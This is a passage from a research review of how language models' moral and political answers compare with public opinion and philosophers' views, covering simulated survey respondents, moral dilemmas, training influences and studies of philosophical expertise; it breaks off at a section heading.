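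### Simulated members of the public

Opinion polls that use simulated respondents have had similar problems. The Pew Research Center tested "digital twins", simulated respondents built from profiles of people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins gave poor estimates of public opinion and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. One would expect both errors if a model gives the most likely answer for each profile.

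*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Depending on the topic, the models exaggerated or understated the differences between groups, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Using the survey's average for every group would have been more accurate overall than using the models' answers. The models were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, such as people with less education or lower incomes.

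Few of these survey questions are about morality, but the results undermine a common remedy for models that give uniform answers to moral questions. A researcher who finds that a model always opposes the death penalty might ask it to answer as 1,000 different Americans. The answers would probably vary more, but the researcher couldn't assume that they matched how many Americans support the death penalty, or which ones do.

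### Everyday dilemmas

Models also show less disagreement than people when they give their own judgments. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, 2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with about 32 human verdicts on each. For example, one poster asked about refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school. To reduce the risk that models had memorised the verdicts, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove the forum's style from the posts and kept only those it could no longer identify as coming from the forum.

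The researchers asked each model for a verdict as many times as people had given one, at temperature 1, and compared the share of the model's verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable with the share among people. The average gap was 0.25 for the best individual models, which were from OpenAI, and 0.28 for Claude models. Pooling the verdicts of several models reduced the gap to 0.22.

The models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed, and the gap grew as agreement fell. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap was about 0.34 for the OpenAI models. If people split evenly on a dilemma, a gap of that size means a model gave one verdict about 84% of the time. Chance would explain only part of this gap, since two groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would typically differ by about 0.10. A model that always repeated the majority's verdict would also show a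 growing gap, from 0.05 when 95% of people agreed to 0.5 when they were evenly split.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations into 60 categories, such as honesty and justice. The ten most common made up 82% of the models' mentions but only 35% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both groups, so the models mostly used the same common values as people but relied on them much more heavily. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some of this difference could come from style, because forum users write about particular relatives and bills while models tend to name principles. Some could also come from the sorting, which was done largely by software.

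Russo and colleagues developed Dynamic Moral Profiling, a method for widening the range of values in models' answers. It measures how often people cite each value when they discuss a topic. It then draws a set of values at random, with the common ones more likely, and tells the model to judge the dilemma using them. Drawing new values for each answer improved the match with human judgments by 64.3% and increased the diversity of values by 13.1%. The method needs human explanations, so it can't replace asking people. The results suggest that models can argue from less common values when told to.

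*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human behaviour, found a similar difference between easy and contested questions. Training models to follow instructions made them better at predicting people's answers when most people agreed, and worse when opinion was divided. Models without that training may do better on divided questions partly because their answers are close to random.

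### Kidney allocation and the option of a coin flip

A person can express uncertainty in a single answer by declining to choose. The best evidence on whether models do the same comes from *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), which gave nine models choices that participants in earlier studies had made. Each choice was between two patients who needed the same kidney and differed in traits such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents.

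In one experiment with 14 pairs of patients, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time. When the researchers gave each model the same pairs 60 times, it chose the less popular patient between 0.2% and 6% of the time, depending on the model. This is weak evidence that models differ from individual people, because one person asked 60 times might be just as consistent as a model.

The coin-flip experiment is more informative. People often chose to flip a coin when they had that option, but models almost always picked a patient. Training the models on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, though their pattern still didn't fully match that of people.

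In *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State University article about the study, Hosseini says people may choose the coin because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. If so, a model that picks a patient isn't necessarily missing a moral insight. But some people may choose the coin because they think the patients have equal claims, and a model that never chooses it treats close cases as clear.

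The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their decisiveness may depend on the prompt format. When Pourdavood asked Claude Sonnet 4 for advice, it usually set out several views before leaning towards one. The prompts in the kidney study required a choice in a fixed format, which left little room to set out several views.

### Asking a model how much people disagree

The evidence so far comes from asking models for individual answers, either as themselves or as people described to them. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, instead asked models about the disagreement itself. They used 144 short moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and 38 questions about family values from a survey of 32 countries.

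Their baseline was the usual method of asking a model the same question hundreds of times and treating its replies as a population. They compared this with asking the model once, either for the percentage of people who would choose each answer or for the mean and standard deviation of people's answers. They also averaged the distributions from these two prompts.

Asking directly generally worked better on the moral scenarios, whether measured by total variation, Wasserstein or Jensen–Shannon distance. The best wording varied by model. GPT-5 did well when asked for percentages, while GPT-3.5 did much better when asked for a mean and standard deviation. Qwen-3-32B returned usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

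The comparison is not quite fair for those scenarios, because the model gave its own rating when the question was repeated but predicted people's answers when questioned directly. The family-values test avoids this problem. In its repeated question, the model was told to answer as one randomly chosen participant, so it was making a prediction under every method. Repeated answers still gave the worst match for both models tested, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Dillion and colleagues also used Llama to simulate 500 participants per country from their demographic details, which worked better than repeating the question but not as well as the best direct prompts.

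A model asked to answer as a random participant seems to give a typical participant's answer each time. The same model can describe a wider range of answers when asked for the range, so a narrow set of replies doesn't show that it lacks information about the disagreement. Memorised results are unlikely to explain this, because the survey organisation published the data after both models' training had ended, although earlier rounds had asked many of the same questions.

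The models estimated people's average ratings much better than they estimated how much people disagreed. Their estimates of the average rating for each scenario had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with people's averages, but their estimates of the standard deviation had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.53 with the real ones, with GPT-5 the highest. The paper's claim that its prompts recover "the full range" of human responses is therefore too strong. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. GPT-5 reported less confidence where people disagreed more, but its confidence did not predict how far its own rating would be from people's average.

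These results suggest that a model that always gives the same answer may still be able to report how much people disagree, even though its own answers don't reproduce that disagreement. Researchers who want to estimate the spread of opinion should ask the model for percentages and check them against real surveys, because simulating individuals is less reliable.

Varying a model's answers would be a poor way to show people seeking advice that the public disagrees. If a model condemned eating meat in half its conversations to match a divided public, two people with the same question could get opposite verdicts by chance. The model could instead give its view and say roughly how many people disagree. Without that information, users who all receive the same verdict could easily think a contested question is settled.

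The same approach would help explain Shi and Haupt's findings. A researcher could ask GPT-5.1 what percentage of philosophers of biology hold the biological view of personal identity. An answer near 90% would mean that the model's estimate for the group is as stereotyped as its simulated philosophers were. An answer of 30% would suggest that the model has more accurate information about the group, and that asking for one answer per philosopher hid it.

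## What in training shifts a model's moral answers

Most current models are more permissive about sex than the world's public, stricter about violence and punishment, and closer to Biden's voters than to Trump's. Possible causes include the text the models learned from, the people who rate their answers during post-training, the principles their developers write down, and the language of the question. The clearest test would be to train the same model twice and change only one of these. Few researchers can afford to do this with a large model, so much of the evidence comes from models that differ in several ways at once.

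### Models trained on old text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. When The Economist gave Talkie its survey questions, the model's answers rated God as extremely important and included the phrase "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain", according to excerpts on Why Evolution Is True. Its answers also favoured law and order more than those of any current model the magazine tested.

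*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared Talkie with GPT-5.5 on 12 moral questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey. It turned each question into an unfinished sentence, such as "The death penalty for a person who has committed murder is", and had each model complete it 25 times with a one-word judgement and then a reason. The two models gave opposite judgements on ten of the 12 questions. Talkie's answers described the death penalty as justifiable because murder "cannot be too severely punished". They also supported spanking and described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful".

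The figure of ten out of 12 overstates how much the models would differ on moral questions in general. Yakura and colleagues wanted contested topics, so they shortlisted the General Social Survey questions on which American opinion had changed most. They also had to make GPT-5.5 pick a side, because in 94 of 300 earlier replies it had discussed the question without taking a position.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text, because Talkie and GPT-5.5 also differ in size, developer and post-training. Talkie was also exposed to modern influences. Levine and colleagues trained it to converse using examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Some later text also got through their filters, and the model has information about the United Nations. These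 influences would probably make Talkie's moral answers more modern, so they are more likely to have narrowed the gap with GPT-5.5 than to have created it. It is unclear how far they affect the 12 answers, because Yakura and colleagues describe their version of Talkie as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no instruction tuning in another.

A better comparison is possible because Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin", which has the same design as Talkie and used the same amount of computing, but was trained on web pages. They report the twin's results on tests of language, numeracy and knowledge, but not its answers to moral questions. If someone gave both models the same 12 sentences before any post-training, any difference in their responses would have to come from the training text. That difference could reflect the kind of writing as well as its date, since almost everything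 in Talkie's collection had been printed and much of the web is informal.

Talkie's answers also match majority opinion poorly. Yakura and colleagues compared the side Talkie took on the eight Gallup questions with the majority in the earliest available poll, and five matched. A model that answered at random would match at least five about 36% of the time. The polls date from the mid-1930s to 1969, so Talkie might match the opinion of 1930 better. But there is no strong reason to expect a close match, because the people who wrote for publication in 1930 were a small and unrepresentative part of the population.

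Old text can also teach a model prejudices that appear only when a prompt raises the subject. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them continued with a hostile stock figure, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Given the neutral opening of a news report from Warsaw, another wrote a birth notice. Two samples can't show how often such models express prejudice, but the first shows that the model that wrote it had learned some.

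For modern text, the nearest equivalent is GPT-3 in 2021, before OpenAI had given it much post-training. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. It recast Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. It turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice that assumed fixed differences between the sexes. Its summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because the documents' authors had already negotiated wording that many countries could accept.

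Johnson and colleagues link these changes to the training text, more than 93% of which was in English and much of it American. Their evidence is a set of close readings with no second model for comparison, so it suggests that the training text was the cause but can't rule out others. The hostility to gun control and immigration is closer to American conservatism than to the northern European liberalism that current models resemble, so training on modern English text doesn't automatically make a model liberal in that way.

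### The same model before and after post-training

A tuned model has the same pretraining as its base model, so any difference between their moral answers must come from post-training or from the way each handles the prompt, since a base model continues a text and a tuned model answers a user. Comparing the two can't show which part of post-training was responsible.

In an early study from 2022, Anthropic tested whether models agreed with statements that a language model had written to fit particular outlooks. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* explains the results. Training on human feedback made models agree more with both liberal and conservative statements, and with both Christian and atheist ones, which seems partly to reflect a growing tendency to agree with any statement. But agreement rose more for liberal statements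 than for conservative ones, so models shifted left overall, and they also shifted from utilitarianism towards virtue ethics. A few months later, Santurkar and colleagues found a similar shift towards the views of liberals and graduates.

The blog suggests that this could have happened without raters rewarding liberal opinions. They rewarded answers that seemed nice and helpful, and the models may have learned to answer every question, including political ones, as a nice, helpful person would. The blog offers this only as a theory. Testing it would require training copies of one model on ratings from different groups of people, which neither of these early studies did. The 2022 models had also learned only to be helpful, without the training against harmful answers that companies normally add.

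Tam's more recent *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which used a different model and different methods, found that tuning made the model less likely to take sides rather than more left-wing. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model took whichever side the opening words suggested. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster for Americans. It completed sentences about the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal American Civil Liberties Union in each organisation's own voice. The tuned version described both organisations from the outside and listed arguments for and against abortion access.

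Tam also measured the models' internal activity along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress. Scores for the 84 prompts spanned a range of 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the tuned one. Tam found this direction in the tuned model, so the base model's scores can't be read as left or right. But pushing the tuned model's activity along the direction can still make it write partisan text, which suggests that post-training suppresses partisan voices without removing them.

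Tam argues that other studies may find a left lean because they force a model to pick one side when it would normally give both. Röttger and colleagues found that many models argue both sides when they can, which fits this explanation. But forced choice can't explain why models nearly always pick the left-leaning answer, since a model with no lean would pick it about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 also leaned towards one side in most of its free-text advice.

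Post-training shifts different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of models on whether they put personal preference above cultural norms. Tuning moved Llama strongly towards personal preference and Qwen slightly, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norm.

The best causal evidence comes from *Value Drifts* by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), who did the post-training themselves. They trained copies of base Llama and Qwen models, with three to eight billion parameters, on different collections of example answers. One collection, WildChat, contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. The other, Alpaca, contains synthetic instructions and answers. The researchers then asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics and used GPT-4o to classify the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed.

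On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. Training a copy of the same model on Alpaca raised that share by only one point and the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Since both copies started out identical, the training examples caused the difference.

Bhatia and colleagues also tested the later stage of post-training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers to the same question. They conclude that this stage usually changes little, because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset tend to express the same values. The table gives the change in the share of supportive answers under three common training algorithms.

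| Change in supportive answers, percentage points | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Some of these changes are larger than the 15 points from Alpaca, so "little" seems too weak. With PPO and SimPO, the new support came almost entirely from answers that had been neutral. DPO increased opposition as well, by 6 to 10 points. Supporters of all three causes are usually liberals, so the table doesn't show whether the models became more liberal or just more likely to endorse whatever the question is about. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, this stage could change a model's stance, in ways that depended on the algorithm. Ratings can therefore shift moral answers, but the experiments didn't vary who the raters were.

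### Developers' written principles

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a document of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Pourdavood matched the World Values Survey questions with principles from a published version. These principles include choosing the "least discriminatory" response and supporting equality, freedom of thought, and "life, liberty, and personal security".

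Principles of this form would explain why Claude Sonnet 4 so often chose the end of a scale. The least discriminatory answer to a question about unwelcome neighbours is to object to nobody, so a model that always picks the least discriminatory answer would not pick a moderate one. A principle favouring life would also fit Claude's complete rejection of the death penalty. Pourdavood also notes that the model readily denies that men make better leaders than women but won't say whether it believes in God. It was probably trained to treat equality as a principle and faith as a personal matter on which an AI should not claim a view.

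Pourdavood's experiment didn't test any of this directly. It removed only the system prompt, a short instruction to complete a survey and choose the option that best represents the model's view. Without it, refusals rose from 15% to 44% of replies. On the 33 questions the model answered both with and without the instruction, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98. The instruction therefore made the model more willing to answer but had little effect on its positions. Those positions could come from the constitution, the ratings or the original text, and Pourdavood says the study can't separate them. The close match with a smaller Claude model doesn't help separate them either, because Anthropic trained both models in similar ways.

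Most of the 25 models in The Economist's survey came from companies other than Anthropic, and they were also generally more secular and individualist than Western countries. This is evidence that the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude is not the main cause of Claude's similar lean. The constitution may strengthen a lean that would exist without it, or other developers may give raters instructions with much the same content.

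An experiment by Saffron Huang and colleagues, which Pourdavood describes, came closer to isolating the effect of written principles. They trained a model on a constitution drawn from the contributions of about 1,000 Americans, and it showed less bias than a model trained on the constitution Anthropic's researchers had written. This suggests that the content of the principles matters, but the result concerns bias, not positions on questions such as abortion. To test Pourdavood's explanation properly, researchers could repeat the experiment with contributors from Egypt or Indonesia and then ask the resulting models the World Values Survey questions.

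### The language of the question

Asking one model the same question in two languages isolates the effect of the language if the translations are equivalent, but it doesn't show why the answers differ. The cause could be the text available in each language, or post-training that uses mostly English examples.

Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models 260 World Values Survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, 300 times each. The answers clustered more by language than by model, so an American and a Chinese model answering in Chinese tended to give more similar answers than a single model did when answering in English and in Chinese. But most of this separation came from a minority of questions, and on most questions the language made almost no difference.

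The models gave nearly the same answers in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, as in traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. Their answers should have differed if the models had absorbed each population's views along with its language. When Han and Liu placed models and about 6,800 survey respondents on a common scale, the models' positions also differed from people's in all three languages. The 260 questions cover many subjects besides morality, including what Amnesty International does, so the study measures general outlook more than moral stance.

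Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, focused on 13 moral questions. They asked GPT-4o-mini each question ten times in every language that survey teams had used in a country, then compared its answers with that country's. The model's answers varied by language, but this variation did not reproduce the differences between countries. Its answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, they stayed close to typical Western values in every language.

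The paper says at one point that the model is more restrictive on those five subjects than people outside the West. That seems to be a slip, since Western populations are more accepting and the model's answers cluster around theirs. The model condemned tax evasion, bribery and similar offences almost totally in nearly every language. Its answers generally converged, but on political violence they varied more between countries than people's did.

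Part of the lost diversity comes from the study's design. Argentina, Guatemala and Mexico all used Spanish questionnaires, so the model has one set of answers for all three, however much their people disagree. The same is true of Egypt, Lebanon and Morocco, which used Arabic. The stronger evidence of convergence comes from countries with a language of their own.

The language of a question affects political answers more clearly than moral ones. According to Why Evolution Is True, Hannah Waight and colleagues questioned GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media were, the more favourable the answers in its language were to its government, compared with the answers in English. This correlation may have other causes, since countries differ in much besides press freedom, but it is what one would expect if state media made up a large part of the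 training text in a language. Governments put less effort into spreading opinions on moral questions such as divorce, which may be one reason why moral answers change less.

### Whether text alone produces majority views

Training on text alone doesn't seem to produce majority views, or any single set of views. The base Llama model wrote as a liberal after one opening and as a conservative after another, so it had no settled position to compare with a poll. The training text still matters, because it determines which voices a model can imitate and which it imitates most easily. Talkie's answers on God and race, for example, almost certainly came from its training text.

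Post-training turns that range of voices into a default answer. Bhatia and colleagues' results show that the same base model can end up neutral or supportive depending on the training examples, so the shared lean of current models is not inevitable. Models may share it partly because developers use one another's models in training. Training on WildChat passes on GPT-3.5's habit of neutrality, and an early version of Talkie began to answer in modern-looking lists after Claude judged its replies. Moral positions could spread between companies in the same way, although none of these studies traced a case of this.

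When post-training has moved models in a consistent direction, it has usually moved them towards the views of educated liberals. There is much weaker evidence that it moves them towards philosophers in particular. The only sign is the net gain for virtue ethics in Anthropic's 2022 study, and a nice, helpful person might talk about character without having read any philosophy. These studies also don't show a general push towards reformist views, because their questions are mostly about sex, punishment, immigration and party politics, on which educated liberals, philosophers and many reformers agree.

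Bhatia and colleagues' method could separate the three groups if it included questions on which they differ. A researcher could train copies of one base model on several companies' example answers and ask each copy, before and after training, whether eating meat is permissible. If the copies' answers changed from mixed to accepting meat but condemning the death penalty, post-training would be pushing them towards the ordinary views of liberal graduates. If the answers came to condemn animal farming as well, it would be pushing them towards the reformers' views.

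## Whether agreeing with philosophers shows better moral judgement

Most of the models tested agree with most philosophers about executions and early abortion. This agreement is evidence of better moral judgement only if philosophers judge moral questions better than other people, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

### The case for trusting philosophers

Philosophers spend years learning to find the weak step in an argument, and some evidence suggests they do it well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* cites one study in which philosophers did unusually well on short maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers.

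An ethicist may also work for a decade on a question that most people consider for a few seconds when a pollster asks. If moral questions have better and worse answers, and careful argument helps people find them, ethicists should be right more often. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, call this the "booster view", on which philosophical reflection uncovers moral truths that people tend not to accept without it. Their tentative example is that eating meat is bad.

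Some philosophers were well ahead of their contemporaries. Jeremy Bentham wrote a defence of legalising sex between men in about 1785, though he never published it, and England did not begin to legalise it until 1967. John Stuart Mill asked the British Parliament to give women the vote in 1867, half a century before any British woman could vote in a general election. But Aristotle defended slavery and Kant ranked human races by ability, while many of the people who campaigned against the slave trade were Quakers or former slaves with no philosophical training. Instead of relying on a few famous examples, a fair test would compare philosophers' positions on the accepted practices of their day, including positions now forgotten, with those of equally educated contemporaries.

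### Order and framing effects

If philosophers were better moral judges, irrelevant details should influence them less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two other groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order changed philosophers' judgements about as much as the other groups'.

Their second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist*, tested whether some kinds of philosopher could resist the effect. It compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged the trolley case and a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the trolley's path. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equally good or bad when they saw the trolley case first, and 56% when they saw it second. For the other philosophers, the figures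 were 42% and 52%. The larger shift among ethicists could be due to chance, since only 99 of them were in this comparison, but there was no sign that specialising in ethics reduced the effect.

The study also tested framing, using a scenario in which a disease will kill 800 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 of them and one with a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. When the options were worded as numbers of deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the same options were worded as numbers of people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Asking people to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds before answering did not reduce either effect.

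Responding to the wording might be rational if "200 people will be saved" suggests that at least 200 will be. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced answers to the second case each person saw just as much. Instead, those answers were closer to an even split.

These results weaken philosophers' authority most on puzzle cases, where a small shift in responses can change which view is more common. They matter less for capital punishment, where the philosophers' majority is far larger than any order effect in these studies. Everyone in the second study had a graduate degree, so its results don't show how philosophers compare with the general public.

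### The defence of philosophical expertise

Experimental philosophers found that irrelevant factors affected lay people's judgements about thought experiments. Critics replied with the "expertise defence", arguing that this revealed nothing about trained philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested this defence by giving lay people and moral philosophers five cases with different framings. In one, a man on a pier could lure a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark would then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that luring the shark away would result in the swimmers "being saved", and others that it would result in the fisherman "being killed".

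Across all five cases, framing affected both lay people and philosophers. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the shark case, framing had a significant effect on lay people but not on philosophers, which Horvath and Wiegmann count as a real advantage for the philosophers. That is generous, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the groups don't differ significantly. Wiegmann also acknowledged that the lay result would not remain significant after correcting for testing several cases. They conclude that the defence could at best be upheld only for particular biases, if experiments show that philosophers resist them.

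A better reply is that philosophers are skilled at argument, not at reacting quickly to cases. Participants in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study typically spent less than a minute on each trolley case, or between one and two minutes if told to reflect, whereas a philosopher's published view on punishment has usually survived years of objections. But philosophers often base their principles on reactions to cases. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases affected which general principles philosophers later accepted. For example, 62% agreed that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, a well-known principle, after seeing the cases in one order, compared with 46% after the other. The second study did not replicate this effect, so the evidence that unreliable reactions distort philosophers' principles is mixed.

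### What ethicists say and do about meat

Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed several hundred American professors in 2009 about their moral views and their own behaviour. The professors' opinions on "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef and pork" followed the pattern that the booster view predicts, but their behaviour did not.

| US professors | Called regularly eating mammals' meat bad | Ate it at their previous evening meal |
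|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other subjects | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only eight points less likely to report having recently eaten it. In a blog post about the paper, Schwitzgebel (2011) reports that ethicists did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any issue in the survey. Ethicists' behaviour matched their stated views most closely on voting and least closely on giving to charity.

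People can fail to live up to a correct view, so the fact that some ethicists eat meat despite judging it wrong is not evidence that eating meat is acceptable. It does suggest that some of them hold the view weakly. A survey like PhilPapers records which conclusions respondents accept, without requiring them to give anything up. A model trained on their writing would learn the conclusion that eating meat is wrong without learning how few of them act on it.

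The gap in opinion may exist because studying ethics convinces people that eating meat is bad, or because people who already worry about animals are more likely to become ethicists. A classroom study by Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer gives some support to the first explanation. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, the share of students' meal-plan spending that went on meat fell from 52% to 45% after a class on the ethics of eating animals. The study shows that ethics teaching can change what people do, but it leaves open whether the teaching improves their judgement, because a persuasive class in favour of eating meat might have raised that share.

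### Who philosophers are, and how much they disagree

The profession's narrow membership matters more because different groups of philosophers probably give different answers about eating meat. Among all the professors in the 2009 survey, 55% of women and 37% of men called regularly eating mammals bad. If the same gap exists among philosophers, the share calling it bad would be four or five points higher in a profession that was half women than in one that is three-quarters men. Researchers can correct for a gender imbalance by reweighting the answers, but not for whole traditions that are nearly absent from the sample.

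Disagreement among philosophers is a deeper problem for anyone who wants a model to defer to them. They divide almost evenly between three families of ethical theory, so if one of the three is correct, most philosophers favour the wrong one. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate expertise. A medical ethicist trained the program by judging what a doctor should do in various cases, such as when a patient refuses treatment. It could learn only from trainers who agreed with one another, so in practice it predicted what one ethicist would say, and a different ethicist could have produced a different program.

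Philosophers with rival theories agree on many practical questions. Three quarters of philosophers reject capital punishment, and many of them must have reached that view from different theories. Such agreement is good evidence that a view is right if people reach it independently. But most philosophers also have similar educations and political views, which could produce the same agreement whatever their theories.

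### The democratic case for public opinion

Even if philosophers were usually right, that alone would not justify a company building their views into a system used by people who reject them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* distinguishes epistemic justification (whether there is good reason to believe a moral view) from political legitimacy (whether anyone may impose it on others). For example, a voter keeps the right to vote on the death penalty even if a professor has thought about it for longer. On this argument, a model that serves the public should give weight to public opinion, or at least should not covertly argue against it.

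The democratic argument is about authority and gives no reason to think the public's answers are more likely to be true. Its force also depends on the setting. A model that helps decide who receives a public benefit is exercising power, and the people subject to it have a claim to influence its standards. A model that gives an honest opinion when a user asks for one is closer to a newspaper columnist, who may disagree with most readers as long as they know the column is only opinion. That comparison weakens when hundreds of millions of people consult the same few models. Those users also live in many countries, so it is unclear which public a model should follow.

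### Comparing reasons instead of verdicts

Judging a model by its reasons avoids some of these difficulties, because people who disagree about a case can still recognise each other's arguments as good or bad. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) divided moral competence into five components and compared six models with people on each. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date.

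In the first experiment, models and lay people responded to 12 cases from published research. They listed the morally relevant facts, said how important each one was and why it mattered, reached a conclusion, and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people compared pairs of responses without being told which came from a model, and chose the better one on each component. The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases. The researchers had removed morally loaded language from them, and the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details. Professional philosophers also responded to these cases, and 586 new raters judged the pairs.

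The table shows how many of the six models differed significantly from lay people.

| Component | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant facts | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighing their importance | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Explaining why they matter | 1 better | No difference |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | 1 better | No difference |
| Noticing missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

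The differences were modest. GPT-4o had the largest advantage in the published cases, on identifying the relevant facts, where raters would prefer its response to the lay one about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest deficit in the new cases, where raters would prefer its response about 41% of the time. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were not significantly worse than lay people on any component in the new cases, so the "striking reversal" that Kilov and colleagues describe applies to half the models.

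The researchers conclude that published cases make models look better than they are, because what matters in each case has already been picked out, and that is the hard part. That may be right, but the two experiments also used different lay responses. Each compared models with its own small set, and a stronger set in the second experiment would have made every model look worse. The lay responses were also not typical, because the researchers chose the best of several for each case, partly for how persuasive its moral justifications were.

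The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any component, even though the researchers had also chosen the best of three philosophers' responses to each case. This is evidence against philosophical expertise only if lay raters can recognise it. Someone who has never studied ethics might prefer a clear, conventional answer to one that questions how the case is set up. Having other philosophers rate the same responses would help show whether that happened.

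### Whether newer models pick out what matters

Some of the same researchers have since built a much larger test. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant facts in 1,000 short cases. They then added irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat histories and asked again. Software scored how similar in meaning the two lists were. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. A very small model sometimes scored no higher than the unrelated lists, so the test can detect failure.

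Newer models therefore seem much harder to distract. But a model's lists for the original and altered versions of a case can easily be more alike than lists for unrelated cases. A stricter test would be whether they are as alike as two lists for the same unaltered case. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time. The test included no people, so it can't show whether models now do better than lay people or philosophers.

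*MoReBench* (2025) grades a model's reasoning against criteria that philosophers wrote for each case. The best models met roughly 60% to 70% of them, according to the philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on all the other studies of reasoning described so far. Lazar and Menghang Zhu then gave models the instructions that the philosophers had followed and asked them to write their own criteria, which scored as high as 89%. The resulting paper, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), attributes the original low scores partly to ambiguous or incomplete criteria. Its favourable conclusion about models covers only structured dilemmas that they analyse explicitly.

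### Ratings of a model's advice and an ethicist's

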